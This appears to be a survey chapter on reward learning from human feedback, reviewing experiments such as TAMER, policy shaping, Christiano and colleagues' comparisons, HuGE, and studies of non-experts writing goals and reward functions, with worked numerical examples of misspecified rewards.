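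The same paper shows that ordinary Bradley-Terry learning instead selects the *Borda winner*, the option with the highest average share of wins against the others, at least without the penalty that RLHF for language models usually adds to keep the trained model close to its starting point. Which option is the Borda winner depends on what other options are compared. Suppose the example gains a third option, C, which is never vacuuming at all. The sixty households rank the options A, B, C, and the forty with a sleeping baby rank them B, C, A. If nobody makes a mistake and every pair comes up equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons against both B and C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. Adding C therefore makes B the winner, even though no household ranks C first or has changed its mind about A and B. This gives whoever decides which clips to compare some influence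 over the goal, even if every label is honest and correct.

The alternative is to learn a separate reward function for each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method called LoRe, which learns a small set of basic reward functions from everyone's comparisons and describes each person by the weight they give each one. A new person needs to make only a few comparisons, because the software has only a handful of weights to fit. The robot in each home could then follow its own household's preferences. If a single policy has to serve everyone, a voting rule still has to combine the individual rankings. Separate reward functions don't make it easy to account for strength of preference, because a strong preference and careful answering can produce the same pattern of comparisons.

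## Agents trained by non-experts

A theorem can assume a known rate of human error, but in a training run with real people, nobody knows how often they make mistakes, what they overlook or even whether they are still watching. In some of these experiments, human feedback was the agent's only information about the goal. In others, an engineer specified the goal and the feedback only helped the agent reach it sooner, so success is weaker evidence that people can convey what they want.

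### Button presses and TAMER

Several early systems added people's approval to a reward that an engineer had written. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) dropped the engineer's reward. In its method, TAMER, a person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent gets no other information about its goal.

Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which tries to maximize the sum of future rewards, a TAMER agent tries to maximize only the trainer's immediate approval. It learns a model that predicts how much the trainer will approve of each action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone argue that this is enough because the trainer already considers an action's later effects when judging it. When the household robot puts a cup down to open the cupboard door, the owner can see why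 and approves at once, even though no cup has reached the cupboard yet.

After each key press, the software compares its predicted approval with the approval it received and corrects the model by a small fraction of the difference. If the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change, since she may be satisfied or may have looked away. The agent usually doesn't need to try actions at random, because if the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, its predicted approval eventually falls below that of another action and the agent switches. This doesn't help the agent find good actions that the trainer doesn't know about.

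The delay before a trainer presses a key matters more in faster tasks. In the video game Tetris, Knox and Stone counted placing a piece as one action. Each action took over a second, so trainers could easily judge it. In Mountain Car, a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb out. The agent chooses an action about every 0.15 seconds, so it has already chosen another before anyone can react.

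TAMER therefore divides each press among the recent actions. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of a reaction delay of $x$ seconds. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the credit

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

which is the probability that the press was meant for that action. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Suppose the trainer presses "approve" just as an action ends. That action began 0.15 seconds ago and gets no credit, because nobody reacts so quickly. The one before it began 0.30 seconds ago and falls within the window for 0.1 of the window's 0.4 seconds, so it gets 25%. The two before that get 37.5% each. The software then mixes the descriptions of these three actions in the same proportions and corrects its prediction for the mixture. This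 assumes that each press refers to a single action, which Knox and Stone admit is sometimes false.

Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. None of them was told how the agent learned, and for each task at least a quarter couldn't program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers' agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game by their third game. One algorithm that learns from the game's score needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other such algorithms cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better.

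In Mountain Car, the human-trained agents took less total time over 20 attempts than agents using a standard algorithm, although the agents trained by the five weakest trainers did somewhat worse than the better version of that algorithm. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better. Because there were only four of them, this result can at most rule out a large disadvantage for people without that background.

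Knox and Stone (2009) chose the goal and taught the trainers how to teach it. In instructions published in *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, they told non-programmers training a Tetris agent to withhold praise until the move they wanted appeared and then to reward it heavily. They had artificial intelligence students and postdocs training the car first drive it themselves until they knew roughly the fastest way to the top, and warned them not to settle for an agent that merely got there.

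*Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced the linear model in the original TAMER with a neural network that could learn from raw screen images. Nine people each trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. On average, the agents beat their trainers' scores after seven minutes of training and an expert's after fifteen. The trainers could recognise better bowling than they could produce, and a method that copied their play could not have used that ability so directly.

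Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves and stop praising actions they praised at first. They chose a model that could track such changes. COACH, a later method, takes the agent's current behaviour into account when interpreting feedback.

### Policy shaping

TAMER treats a key press as an amount of approval. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposes treating it as a statement that an action is right or wrong. The software then needs only an estimate of $C$, the probability that a given label is correct, and doesn't have to assign a number of points to a "right".

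Suppose an action is as likely to be good as bad before anyone has judged it. If it is good, each "right" has probability $C$ and each "wrong" has probability $1-C$. If it is bad, the two probabilities are swapped. A "right" and a "wrong" therefore cancel out, and only the number of "rights" minus the number of "wrongs", $d$, matters. The probability that the action is good is

$$\frac{C^d}{C^d+(1-C)^d}$$

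With $C = 0.8$ and two more "rights" than "wrongs", this is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%.

The agent also learns from a reward function that an engineer has written, and policy shaping combines the two sources by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose the robot can carry a cup by the handle or by the rim. Its experience so far gives the handle a 20% chance of being the better choice, while the owner's labels give it 94%. The odds in favour of the handle are therefore 1 to 4 from experience and about 16 to 1 from the labels, which multiply to 4 to 1, or 80%. With more experience, the robot could still come to override her labels.

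A wrong estimate of $C$ changes how much the agent trusts the labels. The agent ignores them at $C = 0.5$, while at $C = 1$ a single mistaken "wrong" reduces the probability of a good action to zero. The agent then stops taking that action, so the owner may never get a chance to correct her mistake. Griffith and colleagues tested several estimates with a simulated teacher whose true $C$ was 0.8. Assuming 1.0 made learning faster in both of their small games, but they warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse policy, particularly when feedback is rare.

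The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. At $C = 0.8$, five more "rights" than "wrongs" make an action 99.9% certain to be good, but only if the owner's errors are not systematic.

Griffith and colleagues used only programs as teachers. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) repeated the test with 26 volunteers from a university campus. Each volunteer played the video game Pac-Man for five minutes and then watched recorded games, pressing one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. The researchers set $C$ to 0.7. A new agent then played 1,000 games, learning from the game's points while the volunteer's labels influenced its choice of moves. For comparison, the researchers also had the same recordings labelled by a simulated teacher that had one way to win every game.

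| Source of the labels | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers, not told what silence means | 462 | 413 |
| Volunteers, told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| Volunteers, told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated teacher to do best. It did worse than the volunteers because it marked any move that differed from its own strategy as bad, even if the move was part of another way to win. The volunteers accepted several strategies. Human feedback can therefore be more useful than feedback from a simulated teacher that never deviates from its own rule.

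Volunteers gave no label for 30% of moves on average. Treating these silences as approval improved learning, even with volunteers who had been told that silence meant the opposite. This doesn't show that people mean approval when they say nothing, because the recorded moves were better than random ones, so labelling every move "good" would also have helped. Some people never give feedback. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), 48 people worked on a task with a robot in virtual reality and could tell it whether it was doing well. Four never did, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

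Because the game's points defined the goal, the volunteers' labels could not have changed what the Pac-Man agents finally aimed for. Every agent eventually learned to play these boards optimally, with or without labels, and the scores in the table measure how quickly it did so.

### Comparisons and the reward model

An agent needs thousands of hours of play to master an Atari game, so in their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues had people judge only a small sample of clips and used a reward model for the rest. They blacked out the on-screen score so that the agent never saw it.

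The contractors who gave the feedback knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm, and took three to five seconds on average to compare two clips. Training required 700 labels for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game, or between 30 minutes and five hours of work per task. At the American minimum wage, about 5,000 labels would have cost $36, compared with $25 for the computing.

To avoid wasting labels on easy questions, the software trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

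To measure the effect of human error, the researchers also trained agents on perfect labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as perfect ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of perfect labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 perfect labels, which is 40% fewer.

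If random mistakes were the only difference, the rule that the number of labels grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$ would give a rough estimate of people's error rate $e$. Needing 5,500 labels instead of 3,300 corresponds to an error rate of about 11%, and needing twice as many corresponds to about 15%. The true rate could be lower, because Christiano and colleagues suggest two other possible causes of the extra labels. Contractors on the same run may have judged differently from each other, and they worked at uneven speeds, so many labels could come from one short phase of training.

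The agent trained by people failed at one game, Qbert, in which a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. It never got past the first level. The researchers think short clips of this game may be confusing. With perfect labels, the agent eventually came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the game could be learned from comparisons.

Human feedback worked better than the alternatives in two tasks. The score in the driving game Enduro rewards overtaking, which an agent seldom manages by chance, so a standard algorithm learned little from it. People also preferred clips in which the car was catching up with others, so the agent could learn from their feedback before it could overtake. For a four-legged robot called Ant, people's labels worked clearly better than perfect ones, apparently because people favoured clips in which the robot stood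 upright.

The gains in Enduro and Ant have different origins. The Enduro contractors were told to favour passing cars, but they also rewarded progress towards passing without being told to. The Ant contractors favoured standing upright because the instructions made it their first priority, so that gain owes as much to the researchers who wrote the instructions as to the contractors.

People also have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, the agents often did badly. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they played endless, repetitive rallies. Clips from an untrained agent show little skilled play, so the reward model had learned only part of the goal. More careful labelling at the start would not have helped, because the labels were already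 perfect.

The evidence from these experiments is weaker than their influence suggests. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, whereas the results with perfect labels are averages over five runs for the robots and three for the games. A single run can't show whether the same contractors would produce the same agent again. One of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah.

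The researchers themselves also trained the most famous result, a one-legged robot that does backflips, with about 900 comparisons in under an hour. They also trained a two-legged robot to run on one leg and a car in Enduro to stay level with the others. Non-experts therefore labelled none of the three tasks that lacked a ready-made reward function, the kind of task the method was intended for.

### Feedback that steers only exploration

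A reward model learned from people's careless labels may give a high reward to several situations when only one is right, and the agent may get stuck in the nearest one. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*. Their method, HuGE, uses the labels only to decide where the agent should explore, not as a reward.

HuGE starts with a goal that someone has specified as a state of the world, such as the cup standing in the cupboard. People see two situations that the robot has already reached and pick the one closer to the goal. From these answers the software uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each situation's distance $D$ from the goal. It then picks a situation $s$ to return to, with probability

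$$P(s) = \frac{e^{-\alpha D(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\alpha D(s')}}$$

where the sum covers all the situations reached so far and $\alpha$ sets how much the software trusts the estimates. The robot goes back to the chosen situation, tries random actions from there, and adds whatever it reaches to the list.

The policy learns from the same recordings without using people's answers. If the robot was heading for the cupboard but ended up with the cup over the sink, the software stores the recording as a correct example of how to get a cup to the sink. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling. With enough recordings, the robot learns to reach any situation it has visited, so once the cup has ended up in the cupboard, the robot can learn to put it there on request.

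Mistaken answers slow learning down but don't change the goal. Suppose the robot knows two starting points, one in front of the cupboard and one by the sink, at estimated distances of 1 and 3 from the goal. With $\alpha = 1$, it picks the cupboard 88% of the time. If careless answers had swapped the two estimates, it would pick the cupboard only 12% of the time and would need about seven times as many attempts to explore from there the same number of times. But its recordings would still be accurate, and it would still be trying to put the cup in the cupboard.

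Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on a simulated kitchen task with 109 non-experts from 13 countries, aged from 18 to over 65 and of varied educational backgrounds. The researchers suggested that each person give 30 labels, which took less than two minutes, and received 2,678 in total. The resulting agent learned better than one trained with labels from a program. It also did better than an agent trained with 1,670 labels from four people. The researchers take this as a sign that more varied annotators do no harm, but the larger group also supplied 60% more labels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

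They also trained a physical robot arm on a mobile base, starting each task with five demonstrations. It learned to pick up and place an object with about 130 labels over 20 hours, or one label every nine minutes, and to draw with 150 labels over six hours. In tests with artificial errors, learning took longer as the errors increased but still succeeded.

Bad labels can't corrupt the goal because labels don't define it, so someone has to specify the final state in a form that the software can use. An owner who also cares how the robot gets there can't express this by choosing a final state. The guarantee also assumes enough time to explore. With bad labels, a real robot could use up the 20 hours before its arm reached the goal.

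### Recent runs with ratings and comparisons

Newer experiments have not settled how well the results hold across people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had eight participants rate an agent's behaviour and learned reward models from their ratings. It then used these models to train policies to control Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. These policies did slightly worse than ones trained on simulated ratings. The small gap is encouraging, given that some participants used more levels of the scale than others and people often gave different ratings to behaviour with about the same return. But some of the eight reported expertise in machine learning or reinforcement learning, so this was not purely a test of non-experts.

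*Residual Reward Models* (2025) used comparisons from five volunteers, who received a description of the task and a short practice round. The interface showed each clip's true return above the video to help with pairs that were hard to judge. For some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower return, because the behaviour in the higher-scoring clip looked clumsy or roundabout.

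Neither study determines whether a label that disagrees with the return is a mistake. If two clips have the same return but one shows smoother movement, a person who rates that clip higher may be expressing a real preference, but the comparison with simulated labels counts it as noise.

### When the researchers already know the reward

Nearly all of these experiments measured success with a reward function that the researchers had before collecting feedback. A high score is good evidence that the people and the software together conveyed that goal, but not that they would have conveyed a goal the person had chosen.

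An agent can also score lower because it learned what people wanted. Suppose the volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* consistently preferred smooth movements to slightly faster, clumsy ones. An agent that learned this preference would score lower than one that ignored the volunteers. Showing volunteers the return makes such a conflict harder to detect, because those who used it to break ties were passing on the researchers' reward function instead of their own judgement.

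A known reward function can measure things that people can't see when they judge the result. For example, it would have exposed the simulated hand that only seemed to be grasping an object. But it measures only what its designer included. Without the torque penalty that Christiano and colleagues removed from their robot tasks, an agent could get the maximum reward while straining its joints in a way that would damage a real robot.

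Some researchers score the learned reward function directly instead of the agent's behaviour. In *CRED* (2026), participants chose between pairs of robot movements in tabletop and navigation tasks. The researchers measured how closely the inferred reward function correlated with a known one, and also ran the inferred functions on physical robots. A correlation can reveal errors that don't show up in a single successful run. However, it averages over many cases, while a planner selects the one with the highest reward. If the inferred function scores nearly every route correctly but ranks one dangerous shortcut first, the correlation can be high even though the robot will take the shortcut.

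A good score also applies only to the conditions tested. If a robot had learned to seek lamplight instead of clean tables, the mistake would show up only in a test in a kitchen with the lamp off.

Finally, a task has a known reward function only if an engineer managed to write one. People may find it harder to judge behaviour when the goal is hard to define, and researchers then have no score to check for signs that training has gone wrong. In Qbert, the game's score immediately showed that the agent had failed. An owner teaching a robot how she likes her kitchen kept would have to notice the failure herself, possibly from the same kind of short clips that confused the contractors.

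## Experiments in which non-experts write the goal themselves

People who know what they want can also write the goal themselves. The software then has little to infer, because it searches for the behaviour that best fulfils the goal as written. A mistake in the goal can therefore do more damage than a mistaken comparison, which thousands of other answers may offset.

### Goals and reward tables

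Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, compared two kinds of form. On the first, a person ticks the facts that should be true when the robot has finished, and a planning program finds the shortest sequence of actions that makes them all true. The second is a table that pairs every fact with every action, and each cell holds the points the robot gets for taking that action while that fact is true. One action ends the task, so a table might give 50 points for ending the task while holding a suitcase.

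Suppose a video shows a robot picking up a suitcase, carrying it to room B and putting it down. Rani and colleagues call a written objective correct if that behaviour is among the best ways to fulfil it. The objective is **underspecified** if some other behaviour would fulfil it equally well. For example, "the suitcase is in room B" is underspecified if two equally short corridors lead there and the video shows only one. An objective is **overspecified** if it specifies the behaviour uniquely but a shorter objective would have done so too. Adding "the robot is in room B" changes nothing here, since the robot has to be there to put the suitcase down. But in a house with a hatch between the rooms, the added condition would stop the robot from passing the suitcase through the hatch instead of carrying it in.

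This is a weak standard of correctness. A reward table full of zeros makes all behaviour equally good, so it is correct for every video. Rani and colleagues use this table to prove that reward functions can express more than goals can. The planner always picks the shortest plan, so no list of final facts will make the robot take a detour, for example to keep off a wet floor. The table of zeros allows such a detour, although it doesn't encourage the robot to take it.

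They also suggest turning a correct goal into a reward table by awarding points for ending the task while each of the goal's facts is true. This can fail when a goal has more than one fact, because the robot earns points for each true fact even if the others are false. Suppose the goal is for the suitcase to be in room B and the robot to be back at its charger, where it started. If the job takes 12 steps, each fact is worth 50 points, and the discount rate is 0.9, finishing the job is worth 100 × 0.9¹², or about 28 points. Ending the task at once is worth 50, because the robot is already at its charger.

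In the main study, 15 people recruited online watched videos of three tasks: moving a suitcase, stacking blocks, and driving a passenger in a car that also needs charging. They filled in both forms for each video. Rani and colleagues describe them as people without AI expertise, although five of the 15 had taken an AI course and one claimed to be an expert. Two smaller follow-ups changed the videos and the table.

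| Study | People | Correct goals | Correct reward tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Videos that highlight facts becoming false | 5 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Suitcase task only, with points for facts and none for actions | 15 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

The researchers had expected goals to be easier, but people often ticked facts that were true only partway through the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". No plan could satisfy such a goal, because the suitcase can't be in the robot's grip and on the floor of room B at the same time.

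The published results are inconsistent about the 37 wrong goals. All 37 have the label "gave subset", which would mean that people left facts out, but according to the text, 75% added incorrect facts. The text puts the share that left facts out at 0.027%, which is impossible with 37 goals. One goal in 37 is a proportion of 0.027, or 2.7%, so the percentage in the text is probably a misprint, and the "subset" label is probably wrong too.

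The scoring also favoured reward tables. A table counted as correct if the behaviour computed from it matched the video, even if other behaviour would have earned as many points, whereas a goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong. Four of the 21 correct tables were underspecified in this way. Without them, the share of correct tables falls to 38%, still about twice the share of correct goals.

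The first follow-up suggests that the videos caused much of the trouble with goals. Once animations showed which facts had stopped being true, people did about equally well on both forms, with a difference of one answer. But only five people took part. From the second follow-up, Rani and colleagues conclude that including actions in the table had helped people write rewards. The results give this little support, because people did better on the table without actions (67%) than on the original table (47%), and they had only the suitcase task to do.

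All the tasks were deterministic, with six or seven facts and four or five actions, and the researchers note that the robots could not get stuck in loops. The study therefore excluded the kind of reward hacking where a robot repeatedly puts away the same cup. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

Reading an objective was much easier than writing one. Another 15 people saw a finished goal or reward table and picked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with tables, compared with 33% for guessing. An owner who can't write a correct goal may therefore still be able to tell what behaviour a given goal would produce.

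### Four ways to program a household robot

In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ayalew, Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test with 409 people in the United States. The researchers describe their intended users as non-technical, but about a third of the participants had some programming experience, and 7.6% had some experience of reinforcement learning.

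Each participant used one of four interfaces to program a simulated robot in a four-room home. In all four interfaces, the user builds a program by dragging blocks labeled with phrases such as "pick up the coffee" or "I am in the kitchen".

- In sequential programming, the user puts actions in order and can add loops and conditions.
- In trigger-action programming, the user writes if-then rules, such as picking up a toy whenever the robot sees one.
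- In the goal-only interface, the user states one or more goals and gives each a high, medium or low priority. The software turns these priorities into rewards of 5, 3 and 1 and works out the actions itself.
- In the full specification, the user states goals and also lists the actions the robot may try and the features of the home it should keep track of.

The researchers chose priorities instead of numbers because even experts struggle to assign suitable rewards. Each person attempted three of ten tasks, such as delivering coffee to someone in an unknown room. A program counted as correct only if it worked in every simulated trial. Tasks with random elements had five trials with different starting conditions.

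| Interface | Correct programs | Average number of blocks | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 72% | 6.2 | 4.12 |
| Trigger-action | 68% | 10.2 | 4.31 |
| Goal-only | 60% | 2.8 | 4.05 |
| Full specification | 51% | 8.7 | 3.63 |

Goal-only programs were by far the shortest, but people took about as long to write them as the other kinds, roughly five minutes. They were correct significantly less often than sequential programs, while the difference between goal-only and trigger-action programs could be due to chance. Goal-only programs did better than trigger-action ones on tasks with many possible arrangements, such as a toy that could be in any room. If the software searches for a way to get the toy to the playroom, the user doesn't have to foresee every room it could be in.

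People have to foresee too much to write the full specification. About half of those who got it wrong left out an action or a feature that the robot needed. For example, if "pick up the toy" isn't on the list of actions, the robot can't learn to take the toy to the playroom.

### Steps where the software expects an end state

Both experiments found that people describe how to do a task when the software expects only the result. Among those who made mistakes, 34% entered a goal for every step in the goal-only interface, and 38% did so in the full specification. Participants in Rani and colleagues' main study did much the same when they ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase".

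Suppose an owner wants coffee on her desk and enters two goals. "I am holding the coffee" comes first, so she gives it high priority, and "the coffee is on the desk" gets medium priority. As instructions to a person, these are perfectly clear. The software, however, assigns 5 points to any situation in which the robot is holding the coffee and 3 to any in which the coffee is on the desk. If the robot collects these points at every step and the discount rate is 0.92, the value Ayalew and colleagues used, holding the coffee forever is worth

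$$\frac{5}{1-0.92} = 62.5$$

and putting it on the desk at once is worth 3/0.08, or 37.5. The robot picks up the coffee and never puts it down.

If both goals have high priority, holding the coffee and delivering it are worth 62.5 each. The objective is then underspecified, so whether the owner gets her coffee depends on how the software breaks ties. She gets it reliably only if she gives the last step the highest priority. In the one task that called for ranked goals, 30% of the goal-only users who submitted incorrect programs failed to set a clear order.

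Another common mistake arose because the robot perceived only the room it was in and remembered nothing from earlier steps. The software could therefore interpret a goal differently from the person who wrote it. A robot told to clear the kitchen with the goal "I see no toys" could succeed by walking out onto the porch. Ayalew and colleagues found that 20% of incorrect goal-only programs had goals that, from the robot's point of view, contradicted the expected outcome. They suggest giving the robot a memory and knowledge of the whole home, which would let people write such goals the way they think of them.

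Changing how the software interprets the form may also help. It could treat several goals as a sequence, or ask the owner whether each one should still be true at the end. A person could work out from the owner's two goals that they should bring the coffee, so the problem is partly the rule that converts the goals into points.

### Confidence and correctness

People's confidence is a poor guide to which interface works best. Participants in the main study by Rani and colleagues rated their performance at 14.2 out of 20 with goals and 10.2 with reward tables, although more than twice as many of their tables as their goals were correct. Most found goals easier (87%) and more intuitive (73%). Goals also took less mental effort and less time, 82 seconds against 149. An owner offered both would probably choose goals, even though she would be more likely to get them wrong, at least with the original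 videos.

In the larger experiment, trigger-action users were the most confident but not the most accurate. Goal-only users rated their confidence at 4.05 out of 5 on average, although 40% of their programs failed. These averages suggest overconfidence but don't prove it. If everyone with a correct program had answered 5, the others would have averaged about 2.6, which would be a reasonable warning that something was wrong. Researchers would need to compare confidence in correct and incorrect programs to show that people can't tell when they have made a mistake.

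The interface showed users simulations of the robot running their programs from randomised starting positions, but 40% of goal-only programs were still wrong when submitted. Some users may not have noticed the fault, while others noticed it but didn't know how to fix it. Ayalew and colleagues point to the lack of a debugging tool, since a mistake often made the robot stand still, which gave users little indication of which goal was wrong.

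### Reward functions written by trained people

Training in reinforcement learning does not prevent these problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people from four American research universities an hour to write a reward function and train an agent. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research, and more than half were doctoral students. Even so, 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task.

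The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants only had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct answer is 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

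One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy for this table is to stay at the water and keep drinking, for 0.3 points per step, even though the table ranks the situations sensibly enough. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. Even if the agent arrives without getting thirsty, it can eat for only about ten steps on average before it has to return. At 0.7 points more per step than staying at the water, it gains 7 points by eating. On the nine steps back it is hungry and thirsty, and earns 1.3 points less per step than it would have at the water, so it loses 11.7 points, more than it gained.

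Of the participants, 83% weighed situations against each other in this way, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues identify this short-sighted approach as the main cause of the faulty reward functions, and note that earlier research found the same approach in non-experts who gave agents feedback.

Nobody has shown how much of the error in the other two experiments comes from lack of expertise, because the trained and untrained groups did different tasks. By coincidence, 47% of reward functions were correct both here and in Rani and colleagues' main study, but this doesn't mean that the groups were equally skilled. The trained group's task was harder in that their reward functions had to work for every placement of food and water, in a world with random events. When the food and water were at their closest, 83% of their reward functions worked. But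 the trained group also had an hour, could test their ideas, and had four numbers to choose instead of a table of 20 or more.

Expertise probably helps with practical details, such as knowing which actions a robot needs, and an interface can do much of that work. It seems to help less with predicting what behavior a set of individually sensible reward values will produce together. For example, the owner who rewarded the robot for holding her coffee and the researcher who rewarded the agent for not being thirsty made essentially the same mistake.

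The usual remedy is trial and error, but participants who used it adjusted their reward values to suit one learning algorithm and its settings, so the same reward function could produce a very different agent when trained another way. Of 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 had earlier tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one participant's discarded version, the agent spent about 138,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, compared with about 1,000 with the submitted version.

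Booth and colleagues see their results as support for *inverse reward design*, a method that treats a written reward function as evidence of what its author wants. If the author had only nearby food in mind, the software should treat her wishes as uncertain when the food is far away. The same caution would suit goals written by non-experts, but neither experiment with non-experts included it.

### Leaving the reward function to software

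A person can also describe the goal in ordinary language and have a large language model write the reward function. An early system, *Text2Reward* (2023), took a goal such as "push the chair to the marked position" and a code description of the robot's surroundings, and produced a program that computes the reward. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that language can replace hand-written rewards because it captures concepts directly. It gives the example of telling robots to work together efficiently without collisions.

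That sentence doesn't specify how much efficiency to give up for a lower risk of collision. The reward function still needs a number for this, and the language model now sets it. Rani and colleagues similarly question whether what people say contains enough information for the translation.

Much of the research in this area has not asked lay people to write anything. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, using a known reward function to imitate what a person might say. Participants in a study for *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) watched videos of trained agents and rated how well the agents matched a given specification. Both designs can test how well words are translated into rewards, but not whether people put what they want into words.

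In *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues (2026) let people choose their own goals. Freelancers recruited online watched a video of a simulated robot arm moving balls, cubes or fruit, then wrote what they wanted it to do next. They could phrase the request however they liked, but the researchers set some limits on its content, such as asking them not to request several things at once. One language model used the video and earlier requests as context to rewrite each request in precise terms, and split the task into stages. A second model wrote the reward function, usually in several versions. The software trained an agent on each version, and the freelancer picked the best result.

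One person wrote, "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." The language model then wrote code that subtracted half a point whenever the speed exceeded 0.02. The model chose both the speed limit and the size of the penalty.

Across 116 requests, people were more satisfied with the new behaviour than the old 86% of the time. This is encouraging because they chose the goals themselves and often changed them from one request to the next. But they were judging the best of several attempts, and only from video. Satisfaction fell when the researchers removed the step that rewrote requests in context, particularly for requests that made sense only with earlier ones.

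The agents succeeded 87% of the time, but the language model had written the definition of success along with the reward. Srivastava and colleagues found cases in which the model barely changed the previous reward function in response to an unusually worded request, so the agent did very well at the wrong task. They therefore also had roboticists check whether the code matched the request, and the average score was 78%.

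In another case, a person asked the arm to push a ball across the table to a spot next to a bin. Some agents scored well by picking the ball up and putting it there. The person preferred an agent that pushed the ball gently but never got it to the right place, with a success rate of zero. They cared more about the pushing than about where the ball ended up, which nobody could have known from the request.

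Software can also draft a reward function for a person to adjust on a form. *MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026) provides such a form for designers who want to simulate how a human arm reaches for buttons and screens. The user picks a task, checks a picture of the layout and changes the proposed reward function if necessary. Training takes less than an hour, compared with 12 to 48 hours for earlier tools, so a designer can watch the result and revise the reward in the same session. In a workshop with 12 interaction designers, people new to this kind of simulation were able to set up, train and assess one. The participants were professionals, and the tool's makers had largely prepared their tasks, so they had much less to specify than someone starting with an empty form.

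## Experiments on how people give rewards and preferences

A reward button has almost nothing to tell people what a press means, so they decide for themselves, and the learning software may interpret it differently. Several research groups have studied this mismatch by giving people a goal to teach, often to an agent with scripted behaviour, and recording the signals they sent.

### Rewards for the next action

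In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake in a video game called Sophie's Kitchen. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. It used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The participants were not all non-experts, as they rated their machine learning experience at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, with wide variation.

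Participants could send the robot a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse, but they could not tell it what to do. If they dragged on an object, such as the spoon, the reward was supposed to be about that object. The instructions described these rewards as feedback. The algorithm did not use which object people had clicked, because the researchers wanted the clicks only as evidence of what people meant.

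For eight of the 18 people, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object the robot had just used, so most were not feedback in the ordinary sense. Fifteen people also rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf and the robot was facing it. No step of the recipe leaves an empty bowl on the shelf, so the researchers concluded that these people were telling the robot what to pick up next. In interviews, many participants said they had used object rewards this way.

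Suppose the household robot is standing idle in front of the cupboard, and its owner presses "good" to encourage it to open the door. Software that credits the press to the robot's last action will learn that standing idle is good. This error is systematic, because she presses "good" whenever the robot is about to do something useful.

All but one of the participants taught the robot to bake, although a software error interrupted four sessions. The game helped by deducting a point and restarting whenever the robot caused a disaster, such as putting the eggs in the oven.

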